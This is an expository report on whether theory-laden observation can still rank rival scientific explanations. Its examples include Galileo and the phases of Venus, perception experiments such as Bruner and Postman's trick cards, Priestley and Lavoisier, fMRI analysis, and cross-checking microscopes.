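# Theory-laden observation and whether data can rank rival scientific explanations

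## The question and a first example: the phases of Venus

An observation is theory-laden when its selection, content, description or production depends on theoretical assumptions. A doctor who reads 38 °C off a thermometer relies on claims about how mercury expands and how long the glass must touch the patient. She may never have thought about these claims, but if one of them is false, the reading can mislead her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) uses a thermometer to illustrate why all observation is theory-laden in at least this sense.

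Scientists usually try to decide between competing theories by observation. But if observation already assumes some theory, the result may depend more on that theory than on the world. The question is whether such data can still favour one of two rival explanations.

In this report, a theory is a body of general claims or models that describes how some part of the world works. (Philosophers disagree about whether theories are sets of sentences or sets of models, but the disagreement does not affect this report.) Observation is gathering information about the world through the senses or through instruments. Data are the recorded outputs of observation or measurement, such as a number in a notebook or a sketch, before anyone takes them as evidence for a claim. A theory rarely predicts data by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions, which are further claims, such as claims about an instrument,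 that connect the theory to something a person could record. Data give comparative support when they support one stated theory more than another, which they can do without showing that either is true.

### The ideal of neutral observation

The logical empiricists, a group of philosophers centered on Vienna and Berlin between the two world wars, thought that observation could provide a basis for judging theories that was itself free of theory. They treated a test as a comparison of two sentences. One is derived from the theory and its auxiliary assumptions and describes what an observer should find, and the other reports what an observer did find. For the test to be fair, the report must not depend on the theory being tested.

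One proposal was that observation reports describe the observer's own experience, because people can be certain only of how things appear to them. But if a colleague reports how a litmus solution looked to her, nobody else can check whether her experience matches the one they would describe in the same words. Everyday language for experiences is also too coarse to test a precise theory. Carl Hempel, a leading figure in the movement, proposed instead that observation reports describe physical facts that anyone present can check, such as a pointer lining up with a mark on a dial or a test substance changing colour.

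The motive was partly political. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logical empiricists wanted to answer the Nazi idea that Jews and "Aryans" think in fundamentally different ways, and that Einstein's physics was therefore unfit for German students. Evidence that anyone could check would provide common ground.

The logical empiricists wanted a universal observation language whose reports were free of all theory. The search for one failed, and most philosophers of science have given it up. But deciding between two particular theories might require only neutral observations. From here on, a neutral observation is one whose content presupposes none of the theories being compared. A pointer reading may presuppose a good deal about electricity and still be neutral between two theories about planets.

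### Three systems and one planet

An astronomer in 1610 could choose among at least three accounts of the heavens. In the second century, Ptolemy had put a motionless Earth at the centre, with each planet moving on an epicycle, a small circle whose centre travels round the Earth on a larger one. In 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun at the centre and made the Earth a planet. In 1588, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published a compromise in which the Earth stands still, the Sun circles the Earth, and the planets circle the Sun.

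None of these systems implies anything about the look of Venus until one adds an auxiliary assumption, namely that Venus is an opaque ball shining only by reflected sunlight. Given that, its shape in the sky depends on a single angle. Call it φ: the angle at Venus between the direction of the Sun and the direction of the Earth. The lit fraction of the visible disc is

k = (1 + cos φ) / 2.

When φ is near 0°, an observer on Earth sees the sunlit face as a full disc. At 90° half the disc is bright, and near 180° the dark side faces the Earth.

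Venus never appears far from the Sun in the sky, so Ptolemy kept the centre of its epicycle on the line from the Earth to the Sun. Astronomers usually placed the whole epicycle between the two, so it fits inside the larger circle whose diameter is the Earth–Sun line. By elementary geometry, lines from any point inside that larger circle to the two ends of its diameter meet at more than a right angle. In this system, then, φ would always exceed 90°, and Venus would always be less than half lit. It would be dark at the near and far points of its epicycle and, according to Museo Galileo's *Phases of Venus*, at most a thin crescent in between.

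In Copernicus's system Venus circles the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so φ runs through its whole range. Venus is nearly full when it is on the far side of the Sun, half lit when it appears farthest from the Sun in the sky, and a crescent as it moves to the near side. The radius of its orbit is about 0.72 of the Earth–Sun distance, so its distance from the Earth varies between about 1.72 and 0.28 times that distance. Its apparent diameter should therefore grow about sixfold from full to thin crescent.

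The change in Venus's apparent size alone doesn't distinguish the two systems. To match how far Venus strays from the Sun, Ptolemy had to give the epicycle's radius the same proportion, 0.72 of the distance to its centre, which produces the same sixfold change in size. The systems differ in the shape they predict at each size. In Copernicus's system Venus regularly appears small and round, which is impossible in Ptolemy's.

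Tycho's system predicts the same phases as Copernicus's because the phase depends only on the relative positions of the Sun, Venus and the Earth. Tycho's system describes the same relative motions as Copernicus's, but from the Earth instead of from the Sun, so every distance and angle among the three bodies stays the same. Measuring the phases more precisely with a better telescope would therefore not distinguish the two systems.

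### What Galileo saw, and what he had to assume

On 5 December 1610, Galileo's former pupil Benedetto Castelli wrote to him outlining this argument. He asked whether Galileo had seen Venus sometimes with horns and sometimes without, as it should appear if Copernicus was right. Galileo replied on 30 December (translated in Rosen 1965, *Copernicus on the Phases and the Light of the Planets*) that he had been watching Venus for about three months. He had seen it small and round, then larger but still round, then losing its roundness on the side away from the Sun until it was a semicircle. It was now growing horns, and he predicted the rest of the cycle.

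By 1612, Galileo Galilei was describing the whole sequence of Venus's phases as notorious. In *History and Demonstrations Concerning Sunspots and Their Phenomena* (1613), he wrote that the planet's apparent diameter changes by a factor of six, and concluded "with absolute necessity" that Venus revolves about the Sun.

Not everyone believes Galileo made the autumn observations. Blåsjö (2021), in *Galileo could have simulated his early data on the phases of Venus*, covered half of a white spherical lamp in black, photographed it in an empty parking lot from positions matching the Earth's, and reproduced the appearances in Galileo's report. These included the quick change to a half disc and the long period at that phase, which Galileo's defenders had thought he could not have faked. Blåsjö grants that this is not evidence that Galileo did fake them. The dispute is more about who deserves the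 credit than about the planets, since anyone with a decent telescope could follow Venus through its next cycle.

The inference from the phases to the path of Venus used two auxiliary assumptions. One is that Venus is opaque and reflects sunlight, which had been an open question. According to Galileo, Copernicus had to suppose that Venus either glowed or let sunlight through, because he could not otherwise explain why nobody saw it horned. Copernicus is often said to have predicted the phases, but Rosen traces that story to lectures that John Keill published in 1718, and the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who went through the earlier literature in 1847, found no sign of it. The telescope settled both whether Venus is opaque and what path it takes. A glowing or transparent Venus would always look round under either system, so horns of any kind count against it. A defender of Ptolemy could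 not explain the phases by moving the whole epicycle beyond the Sun, because φ would then always be less than 90° and Venus would never look horned. To look nearly full at some times and horned at others, Venus has to pass both nearer than the Sun and beyond it.

The other assumption is that the telescope can be trusted, and Galileo's own record on this is mixed. In the same letters he insisted that Saturn was three bodies almost touching, that no change had ever been seen in them, and that colleagues who saw an oblong had poor telescopes or poor eyes. By December 1612 he could no longer find the two companions and wondered whether his telescope had produced an illusion. Christiaan Huygens, using a stronger telescope, later explained the appearances by a ring. The phases of Venus were easier to observe reliably because the telescope only had to show a coarse shape correctly. It is hard to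 see how a flaw in the lenses could turn a disc into a crescent on a timetable that followed the planet's position relative to the Sun, but this is still an argument about telescopes that someone had to make.

### Proving, making probable, favouring

Museo Galileo notes that Galileo thought the phases of Venus confirmed Copernicus's system, even though they also fit Tycho's. Whether he claimed too much depends on what "confirm" means, and people often confuse three claims here.

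Data prove a theory when, given the auxiliary assumptions, they rule out every alternative. The phases come close to proving that Venus goes round the Sun, the conclusion for which Galileo claimed "absolute necessity". They don't prove that the Earth moves, because Venus also circles the Sun in Tycho's system. Orazio Grassi, who taught astronomy at the Jesuit college in Rome, described Tycho's system to his students. He made no logical mistake in accepting what the phases showed about Venus while staying cautious about which system to prefer.

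Data make a theory probable when, taken with everything else known, they leave it more likely true than false. This depends not only on the phases but also on how plausible the theory was beforehand, which other rivals are in play, and the rest of the evidence. Danielson (2014), in *The Case Against*, an article on the resistance to Copernicus, argues that observational evidence at the time supported Tycho. For example, a moving Earth should make the stars appear to shift over the year, and nobody could detect a shift. Vanin (2026), in *The Tychonic system*, disputes that Tycho's scheme was ever a credible alternative, and defends Galileo's decision to leave it out of his later *Dialogue* on the systems of the world. If Vanin is right, Copernicus's theory may well have been probable by then. But the reason to prefer it to Tycho's scheme would be whatever made that scheme implausible, and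 the phases did not contribute to that.

Saying that data favour a theory is a weaker claim, and it is incomplete until we name a rival. The phases of Venus favour Copernicus over Ptolemy because they are what we would expect if Copernicus were right and could not occur if Ptolemy were. This comparison is expressed in probability theory as a number, the likelihood ratio. The phases favour Tycho over Ptolemy exactly as strongly, so they do not favour either Copernicus or Tycho over the other.

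Tycho's system is false, so data can favour a false theory even when no one has misread them. A true theory can also lack support. According to Crupi, much historical and philosophical research has converged on the view that the early Copernicans held a true belief without adequate justification from 1543 until about 1600.

### The sceptical argument

From the late 1950s Norwood Russell Hanson, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that observation is too entangled with theory to play the part the logical empiricists had written for it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998) gives the resulting worry compactly: if theories select their own evidence and then give it meaning and credibility, testing seems "circular and self-serving". Spelled out, the argument runs:

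1. All observation depends on theory.
2. An observation that depends on a theory favours the theory it presupposes over that theory's rivals.
3. If observations favour a theory only because they presuppose it, they give no independent reason to rank it above its rivals.
4. So observation cannot rank rival theories.

The thermometer makes the first premise hard to deny, at least in its mild form, and the third is close to a truism, so the argument depends mainly on the second. That premise looks wrong when applied to Venus. Galileo's observations presupposed something about lenses and light, so at most the premise implies that they favoured those assumptions over rival accounts of lenses and light. It implies nothing about Ptolemy and Copernicus unless the observations also presupposed one of their systems.

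A sceptic can fairly answer that Venus is an easy case. Everyone in the dispute knew what a crescent was, and nobody's theory of optics depended on whether the Earth moved. Other tests are harder because scientists may need the theory being tested to build the instrument or interpret its output, and the two camps may not even agree on how to describe what they have seen. The Venus example shows that the second premise sometimes fails, but not how often.

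The same question arises about artificial neural networks. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how strongly each result counts in the next step. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Researchers with access to a network can read all of these numbers exactly, so they don't face the doubts about accuracy that a telescope's lenses can raise. But interpreting an activation of 3.7 as a sign that the network has detected a French word, for example, requires an assumption about how networks represent words. Researchers who start from different assumptions can give rival explanations of the same numbers.

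## Four ways in which observation depends on theory

The sceptical argument needs the premise that a theory-laden observation favours the theory it presupposes. Whether that premise is true depends on how the theory affects the observation. A theory can affect what scientists look for and write down, what they see when they look, what the words in their reports mean, and what they take an instrument's reading to measure. Philosophers often fail to distinguish these. *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, gives the philosopher Harold Brown's list of six different claims that go by that name, some plainly true and others either trivial or false.

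For each of the four, we want to know whether it could tilt a comparison between two theories, that is, make the data favour one of them more than they otherwise would, whichever theory is true. If two doctors disagree about what is causing a fever but read the thermometer in the same way, their beliefs about mercury don't favour either diagnosis.

### Selection: what scientists look for and record

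Nobody can record everything. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching a stone swing on a string. The Aristotelian thinks the stone is trying to fall towards the centre of the Earth and the string is in its way, so he measures the stone's weight, the height from which it starts and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo thinks of the swing as part of a circular motion, so he measures the length of the string, the angle and the time per swing. (As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is a thought experiment, since there are no records of Aristotelians experimenting with pendulums.)

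Neither man would write down anything false. The time per swing grows with the square root of the string's length and hardly depends on the weight. A one-metre pendulum takes about two seconds to swing out and back, and a four-metre pendulum takes about four. But the Aristotelian's notebook has no column for length or time per swing, so nobody could use it to test this regularity. Its entries wouldn't count against Galileo's theory either, and anyone who became interested could go back and measure the string.

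Discarding data is more dangerous than failing to collect them. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began studying how drops of liquid splash on a hard surface. He lit each splash with a flash and drew the image that stayed in his eye. The drawings he thought typical showed rays spreading evenly from the centre. When he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find irregular splats. He checked his old drawings and found that he had drawn some lopsided splashes all along, but had dismissed them as accidents. Anyone who used only the typical drawings to compare a theory of symmetrical splashes with a rival would have reached the wrong answer.

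Robert Millikan, who measured the charge on oil drops to find the charge of a single electron, wrote "Publish" beside his data for the second drop of 16 April 1912. Then he calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with the values from his other good sessions, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why he left it out. If an experimenter drops every result that disagrees with the rest, the remaining results will agree with each other whatever electrons are like.

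So selection can bias a comparison, at least when scientists choose which data to keep after seeing which theory the data favor. One remedy is blind analysis, in which scientists fix the rules for discarding data before they can know how the rules will affect the result. Votsis, Tacca and Schurz (2015), in *Theory-Ladenness Special Issue*, report that the physicist and historian Allan Franklin recommends it for physics experiments. Blind analysis would have stopped Millikan from dropping a result because he disliked it, but it would not have helped the Aristotelian, who never thought of measuring the string.

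### Perception: what observers see

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1965, first published in 1958), Hanson imagined Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler standing on a hill at dawn. Kepler thought that the Sun was fixed and the Earth moved, and Tycho thought the reverse. Hanson asked whether they see the same thing in the east.

One answer is that both men see the same thing and then interpret it differently. The same light forms the same image on their retinas. Each would draw a bright disc between a patch of green and a patch of blue, and the two drawings could be identical. Hanson accepts these similarities, and he accepts that the men are looking at the same object, since otherwise there would be nothing interesting to ask. But he thinks the retinal images are irrelevant. The two men have four of them in total, all tiny and upside down, and no astronomer is talking about them when he says that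 he sees the Sun. A drunk or hypnotised man might fail to see the Sun even though his retinas responded as usual.

Hanson also denies that people first see and then interpret. His main evidence is a set of drawings, including the outline of a transparent cube that people see sometimes from above and sometimes from below. When the cube flips, the lines on the page stay the same, and the viewer would copy them the same way. Yet the viewer has not done anything we would ordinarily call interpreting. A person can be halfway through an interpretation, as a historian might be when studying a war, but nobody is ever halfway through interpreting the cube. According to Hanson, what changes is how the viewer organises the lines. This organisation is not another line in the drawing, just as a tune is not another note. He concludes that seeing is "theory-laden", because what people already know about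 a thing shapes how they observe it.

Even if Hanson is right that Tycho and Kepler see different things at dawn, their observations don't favour either man's theory. Their drawings of the dawn would match, and so would their records of when the Sun cleared the horizon. Both theories predict these records, just as Tycho's system and Copernicus's predict the same phases of Venus. The comparison would be biased only if Tycho offered "I saw the Sun move" as evidence, and Kepler could then ask for positions and times instead.

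Kuhn went further, writing that what people see depends partly on what their "previous visual-conceptual experience" has taught them to see, and that after a revolution the scientist "works in a different world". One of his examples is Uranus. At least seventeen times between 1690 and 1781, astronomers recorded a star where Uranus must have been. In 1781 William Herschel, using a better telescope, noticed that the object had a disc and announced a comet. Astronomers accepted that it was a planet only after months of failing to fit a comet's orbit to it. But the example doesn't clearly show that anything looked different to them. Herschel saw a disc because his telescope was good enough to show one. Later astronomers could also use the old positions of the "star" to work out the planet's orbit, so the earlier observers had recorded its position correctly even though they misclassified it.

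Evolving Thoughts distinguishes a weak thesis, that prior knowledge shapes perception, from a strong one, that people can perceive only what their worldview permits. The post attributes the strong thesis to Kuhn and rejects it, partly because children learn to see before they have a worldview. Kuhn had some experimental evidence but called it only suggestive.

### The trick playing cards

In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed five playing cards to each of 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe, using a tachistoscope, a device that can display a picture for a few thousandths of a second. One to four of the cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second. After every exposure the students reported everything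 they saw or thought they saw, and a card counted as recognised after two correct answers in a row.

On average, students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They had recognised all the normal cards by 350 milliseconds, but only 89.7 per cent of the trick cards even at one second. Of the 28 students, 27 reported a trick card as a normal one at least once, for example by calling the red six of spades the six of hearts. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

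When Bruner and Postman showed students spades and clubs painted red, half the students reported in-between colours such as purple, rusty black or "olive drab". Only 15 per cent reported such colours for the normal red cards. All the red cards had the same slightly muddy red paint, so the paint alone can't explain the difference.

Expectations clearly affected what the students said. But when they had a second to look, they got about nine trick cards in ten right, even though the cards contradicted what they knew about playing cards. They also learned quickly. A student who had not yet seen any other card needed 360 milliseconds to recognise a trick card. This fell to 230 milliseconds after one trick card and 84 after two or three. Practice with the device is unlikely to be the main reason, because students who had practised only on normal cards needed 420 milliseconds, though Bruner and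 Postman admit that the design does not cleanly separate practice from expectation. Six students noticed that the symbols were the wrong way up while they were still calling black hearts spades or red spades hearts. They could therefore see a detail that contradicted their mistake about the suit, and four of them went on to recognise the card.

It's also unclear how much of this was perception. A student who glimpses a reddish spade might see it accurately, forget part of it and guess the rest. Bruner and Postman cite an experiment by Karl Duncker that comes closer to measuring how things look. Duncker showed people a leaf and a donkey cut from the same green felt, under a hidden red light, and asked them to match the colour of each by adjusting the green sector of a colour wheel. They set it to 60 degrees for the leaf and only 39 for the donkey, presumably because they expected leaves to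 be green.

The card experiment may also be less secure than its fame suggests. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one re-examination, by Horner and Tung in 2011, and records the outcome as mixed. It quotes their conclusion that their findings don't fit the idea of a resistance to incongruity.

Most scientists have longer than a tenth of a second to look, but some have had to report things that were about as hard to see. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's laboratory in Vienna and Ernest Rutherford's in Cambridge disagreed about whether silicon and certain other elements break up and emit charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Observers looked for these particles by watching a screen for faint flashes. Pettersson's assistants saw flashes from silicon, but Rutherford's did not.

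Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick went to Vienna and asked Pettersson's assistants to watch the screen. Without telling them, he alternated the equipment between its normal setting and one that kept particles from reaching the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. A reported flash was therefore about as probable without particles as with them, so the likelihood ratio was close to one and the Viennese counts did not support either side over the other.

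The assistants' expectations probably influenced what they reported, and this tilted the comparison. But Chadwick could show this without assuming that Rutherford was right about silicon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone in the dispute agreed to reject Pettersson's data.

### Fodor, Churchland and the limits of belief

The Müller-Lyer illusion suggests that some perception is unaffected by what people believe. It consists of two equal lines with short fins at their ends. The fins fold back like arrowheads on one line and spread outwards on the other. The line with arrowheads looks shorter, even to a viewer who has measured both lines and is certain that they are equal.

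The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this illusion against the claim that scientists with different theories see different things. In *Observation Reconsidered* (1984), he argued that the visual system uses its own limited stock of information and has no access to most of what a person believes. This information may amount to a small theory, such as one about how edges relate to depth. But everyone's visual system uses the same one, so two scientists who disagree about physics should still see the same things.

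Paul Churchland replied in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988) that perception is much easier to change than Fodor claimed. People who wear goggles that turn the world upside down stumble at first, but after a week or two they can move about normally. Trained musicians hear structure in a chord that other people miss. Churchland also argued that even if Fodor were right, everyone's vision would still rest on shared assumptions that could be false, so observation wouldn't be neutral. Fodor answered that people adapt to the goggles by walking around in them for days, not by studying optics, whereas Kuhn's view requires that accepting a new scientific theory can change how things look.

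Some evidence suggests that experience affects the Müller-Lyer illusion itself. Segall, Campbell and Herskovits (1966), in *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception*, compared people from more than a dozen societies. For students in Illinois, the arrowhead line had to be about a fifth longer than the other before the two looked equal. For San foragers in the Kalahari, the difference was close to zero. Perhaps people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to treat the fins as corners. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?*, doubt this, because the illusion also affects several animal species, and children born blind experience it soon after surgery gives them sight. Even if the buildings are responsible, the illusion would depend on where a person grew up, and changing one's mind about a theory would not make the lines look equal.

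Since the 1990s psychologists have claimed to find many more effects of this kind. For example, they have reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks and that rooms look darker to people who have just recalled doing something wrong. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, argued that none of the hundreds of such studies gives compelling evidence that beliefs, desires or emotions change what people see. They described six recurring faults, one of which is that participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find. When Frank Durgin and colleagues told participants that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles, wearing it no longer affected their estimates of the slope.

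Another fault is named after El Greco, who painted unusually tall, thin figures. People once suggested that he had an eye defect that stretched everything he saw, but it would have stretched his view of the canvas too, and the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to the darkened rooms. Participants in the original experiment had rated the room's brightness on a numerical scale, which Firestone and Scholl replaced with patches of grey. If recalling a misdeed made everything look darker, it would have darkened the patches too, and the effect should have vanished from the ratings. The effect remained, so it probably came from how people answered rather than how the room looked.

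Several commentators objected that these tests assume a sharp line between seeing and judging, which the brain may not have. On predictive-processing theories, the brain continually predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions when they turn out wrong. How much it corrects them depends on how reliable it takes the input to be. In the simplest version, if m is the value the brain expects, s the value the senses supply, and a and b the reliability it assigns to each, its estimate is

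(a × m + b × s) / (a + b).

Let 0 stand for black and 1 for red, and suppose someone glimpses a red spade. If the expectation of black has reliability 4 and the glimpse has reliability 1, the estimate is 0.2, which is nearly black. If a longer look has reliability 16, the estimate rises to 0.8. The numbers are only illustrative, but they fit the pattern Bruner and Postman found, including the muddy colours in between.

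Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025), in *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, apply this approach to Hanson. They expect theory to have little effect on early vision when the input is clear, more on how people categorise what they see, and often the most on what they report, because scientific communities have rules about wording and caution. They also argue that a scientific theory is more than a strong expectation about what comes next, because it limits which explanations a scientist will consider and which measurements she will trust. They state the conditions under which their proposal would fail, but they don't test it with new experiments. If it is roughly right, Fodor and Churchland were disagreeing about something that comes in degrees.

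The dispute between Fodor and Churchland matters less for comparing theories than it may seem to. If Fodor is right that everyone sees alike, they may still all be mistaken. Suppose one theory implied that the two Müller-Lyer lines were equal and its rival implied that they were not. Observers would all report evidence for the false theory until someone measured the lines. If Churchland is right that training changes perception, the changes need not favour the theory the observer prefers. A musician trained to hear more in a chord may hear something that conflicts with her preferred account of harmony.

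### Can scientists reason their way to a new way of seeing?

Philosophers usually treat Hanson and Kuhn as allies. Davey (2022), in *What Is Kuhn's Problem?*, argues that this hides an important disagreement about how scientists come to see things differently.

Kuhn compared a scientific revolution to the drawing that people can see as a duck or as a rabbit. Viewers suddenly see a rabbit rather than working out that it is one, and only then can they reason about its ears. Kuhn thought that scientists always reason from within a paradigm, meaning the theories, methods and model problems that their field takes for granted, so reasoning can't take them from one paradigm to the next. He wrote that the change has to happen "all at once (though not necessarily in an instant) or not at all".

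Hanson used similar drawings, but his account of Kepler describes years of argument. Kepler began with Tycho's records of the position of Mars. He tried a circular orbit, but it missed some of the positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's width in the sky. He tried several egg-shaped orbits and found problems with those too. He had thought of an ellipse fairly early but came back to it only after the alternatives had failed, when he had good reasons to take it seriously. Davey says the ellipse was still a conjecture that needed testing, but that Kepler reached it by reasoning, and someone who merely guessed an ellipse on the first day would not have had the same reasons.

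Kuhn could reply that Kepler relied on much of the old physics throughout, and so was still reasoning inside a paradigm. Davey answers that Kepler used parts of the old physics provisionally, ready to give them up. A detective can similarly suppose for a while that a suspect is innocent, without believing it, to see whether the evidence then makes sense.

This is a good reply, but Kepler is not an ideal example. He already believed the planets went round the Sun when he began studying Mars, so he did not have to reason his way there from an Earth-centred system. His work shows that scientists can reason their way out of an assumption as old and as widely shared as circular motion. It is harder to say whether they can always do this when nearly everything is in dispute at once, and that question bears on Kuhn's views about comparing theories.

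The example does count against the sceptic in another way. Tycho believed that the heavens moved in circles, but Kepler used Tycho's observations to show that the orbit of Mars is not a circle. The observations therefore did not always favour what Tycho believed.

### Meaning: what the words of a report say

Two people can see the same thing and write down the same word while meaning different things by it. For example, physicists who thought heat was a fluid called caloric recorded temperatures, as did later physicists who thought heat was the motion of particles. Kuhn argued that in such cases the two sides don't fully understand each other's reports. If he is right, a report that seems to support one theory may not mean what the other side takes it to mean.

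Observers who disagree can often fall back on a description that commits them to less. A doctor whose patient has a fever and red spots might report measles, the symptoms of measles, or just red spots. If a colleague doubts that it is measles, the two can still agree that the patient has red spots.

This was less straightforward in the eighteenth-century dispute about burning, because each side described a measurement in terms of its own theory. Joseph Priestley thought that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier came to think that they combine with oxygen, which Priestley did not believe in. Priestley had taught Lavoisier a test for samples of gas. The experimenter runs the gas into a graduated tube upside down in water, notes the water level, adds "nitrous air" (now called nitric oxide) and notes the level again. In modern terms, the nitric oxide reacts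 with oxygen to form a gas that dissolves in the water, so more gas disappears if the sample contains more oxygen. Priestley thought that the change in level showed how much phlogiston the sample contained, while Lavoisier came to think that it showed how much oxygen was there.

Priestley and Lavoisier could both read the water level, and Lavoisier reported the same levels as Priestley even after giving up phlogiston. They also gave similar figures for how long candles burned and mice survived in closed jars. Lavoisier would have had trouble using Priestley's results if Priestley had recorded only an amount of phlogiston. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kuhn's view would imply that the two men had different visual experiences of the same experiment, but any such difference did not affect the numbers they reported.

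The meaning of terms can therefore bias a comparison when the only surviving record is a report in one side's vocabulary. If the original readings still exist, or someone can repeat the experiment, the other side can redescribe the results in its own terms.

Gerhard Schurz has proposed a way to find terms that both sides can use. As Votsis and colleagues summarise it, a concept is neutral if nearly everyone can learn it from examples under normal conditions, whatever their language, culture and beliefs. Psychologists could test this by experiment. But a concept that passes the test may not be reliable in every use. "Longer than" would presumably pass, yet people misapply it to the Müller-Lyer lines. Observers who agree on where the water stands may also still not know what its level measures.

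### Instruments: what a reading measures

In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1954, first published in French in 1906), Duhem imagined a visitor to a physics laboratory. The visitor sees a battery, coils of wire, small cups of mercury and an iron bar that carries a mirror. A physicist is watching a band of light that the mirror reflects onto a scale. If the visitor asks what he is doing, he will say that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil, not that he is studying how a mirror swings. To understand this answer, the visitor would have to learn some physics, because looking harder at the apparatus won't help.

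Duhem concluded that a physicist's report of an experiment always combines an observation with an interpretation. The physicist watches a band of light but reports a resistance, and he needs theories of electricity and magnetism to get from one to the other. Duhem thought that scientists in fields mathematical theory had not yet reached could follow the physiologist Claude Bernard's advice to keep their minds free of fixed ideas while they experimented. A physicist can't set theory aside, because he needs it to adjust his instruments and to understand what they show.

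Hanson describes two biologists looking at the same stained cell. One thinks a dark cluster is a clot produced by bad staining, and the other thinks it is the Golgi body, a part of the cell. He asks why anyone should distrust the stain here when biologists rely on staining to find other parts of cells that nobody doubts. Another slide prepared in the same way can't settle the question, because the two biologists disagree about what the preparation does to the cell. Images from electron microscopes eventually persuaded most biologists that the Golgi body is real.

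Brain imaging involves many more steps between the thing of interest and what anyone sees. A typical functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) picture shows patches of colour on a brain while a volunteer performs some task. The scanner applies magnetic pulses, which make protons in the blood and tissue give off radio signals, and it detects these signals rather than the electrical activity of nerve cells. The signals fade at different rates depending on how much oxygen the blood carries, so a program can use them to estimate the oxygen level at each place. Researchers then assume that blood just downstream of active nerve cells carries more oxygen than blood near resting ones, and from this they estimate how active each place was. Finally, they test the estimates statistically and give each point a colour.

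The researchers use their eyes to monitor the equipment and the volunteer, and to tell the colours apart on the finished picture. The questions about Tycho and Kepler at dawn hardly arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the important question is whether each step from the nerve cells to the colours is reliable.

A single unreliable step in an analysis can produce a result when there is no real effect. Bennett and colleagues (2009), in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They divided the images of the fish into 8,064 small volumes and tested each one separately, using a threshold that pure noise should pass about once in a thousand tests. Sixteen volumes passed, as if part of the salmon were responding to the photographs. When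 they corrected for the number of tests, none did. An uncorrected analysis of this kind favors "this area responds to the task" over "it does not", because with enough tests it will usually find a response somewhere.

Even a sound method can favour one side in some disputes. Suppose two psychologists disagree about whether the same area of the brain responds to faces and to written words. If they both accept that more oxygen means more nerve activity, the assumption favours neither of them. But if a colleague suggests that the area has an unusual blood supply and that its nerve cells aren't responding at all, the coloured map can't count against her, because whoever made it assumed that oxygen levels reveal nerve activity. To test her idea, they would have to record from the nerve cells with electrodes, which don't rely on blood oxygen. Sometimes scientists have no second method, and must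 interpret an instrument's readings using the same theory they are testing.

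## When a theory-laden observation can still test a theory

Using a theory to make an observation doesn't determine what the observation will show. Around 1900, physicists measured how the brightness of a hot body's glow varies with wavelength and described their results in the language of classical physics. Franklin (2015) points out in *The Theory-Ladenness of Experiment* that the results still conflicted with Wien's law, the classical formula the physicists were testing, and led Max Planck to introduce the quantum.

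The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have begun to ask why theory-ladenness should be a problem. The assumptions behind a reading do no harm if they are correct, and without them a number in a notebook couldn't be interpreted as a temperature. But this doesn't help a scientist who is unsure whether the assumptions are correct, especially if one of them is the theory she is testing. She needs to know whether her observation relies on that theory and, if it does, whether the result could still have contradicted it.

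### Instruments that rely on a different theory

Hanson's two biologists could not agree whether their stain had produced the dark cluster they saw. "Microscopes", a chapter of Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983), describes how biologists dealt with a similar doubt. An electron microscope shows small dark dots in blood platelets, which might be real or might be produced by the microscope. Biologists put platelets on a tiny grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with the electron microscope, and looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement. The electron microscope depends on how electrons pass through matter, and the fluorescence microscope on how some substances absorb and re-emit light. If the dots were not real, two unrelated physical processes would have to produce the same false dots in the same places.

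The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that we can't check a microscope the way we can check a telescope. An astronaut could travel to Jupiter and look at its moons, but no one can shrink to the size of a paramecium. Hacking replied that we can check a microscope with the grids, because we know what was drawn on them. A technician draws a grid large enough to read, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result. The same squares and letters then appear under several kinds of microscope. This is good evidence that microscopes magnify shapes correctly, though it doesn't show that staining a cell leaves it unchanged.

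Peter Kosso, who wrote the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on observation, uses the word independence for what makes such tests fair. An observation is independent of a theory, in this sense, if nobody needs that theory in order to trust the observation or interpret it. Roush (2004), in *Testability and the Unity of Science*, expresses a similar idea with probabilities. Let C be a claim about cells, and L a claim about the lenses of the microscope that a biologist uses to test it. Then

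P(L | C) = P(L).

Learning that C is true would not change the probability of L. So however strongly the biologist believes C, her belief gives her no reason to trust the microscope more or less.

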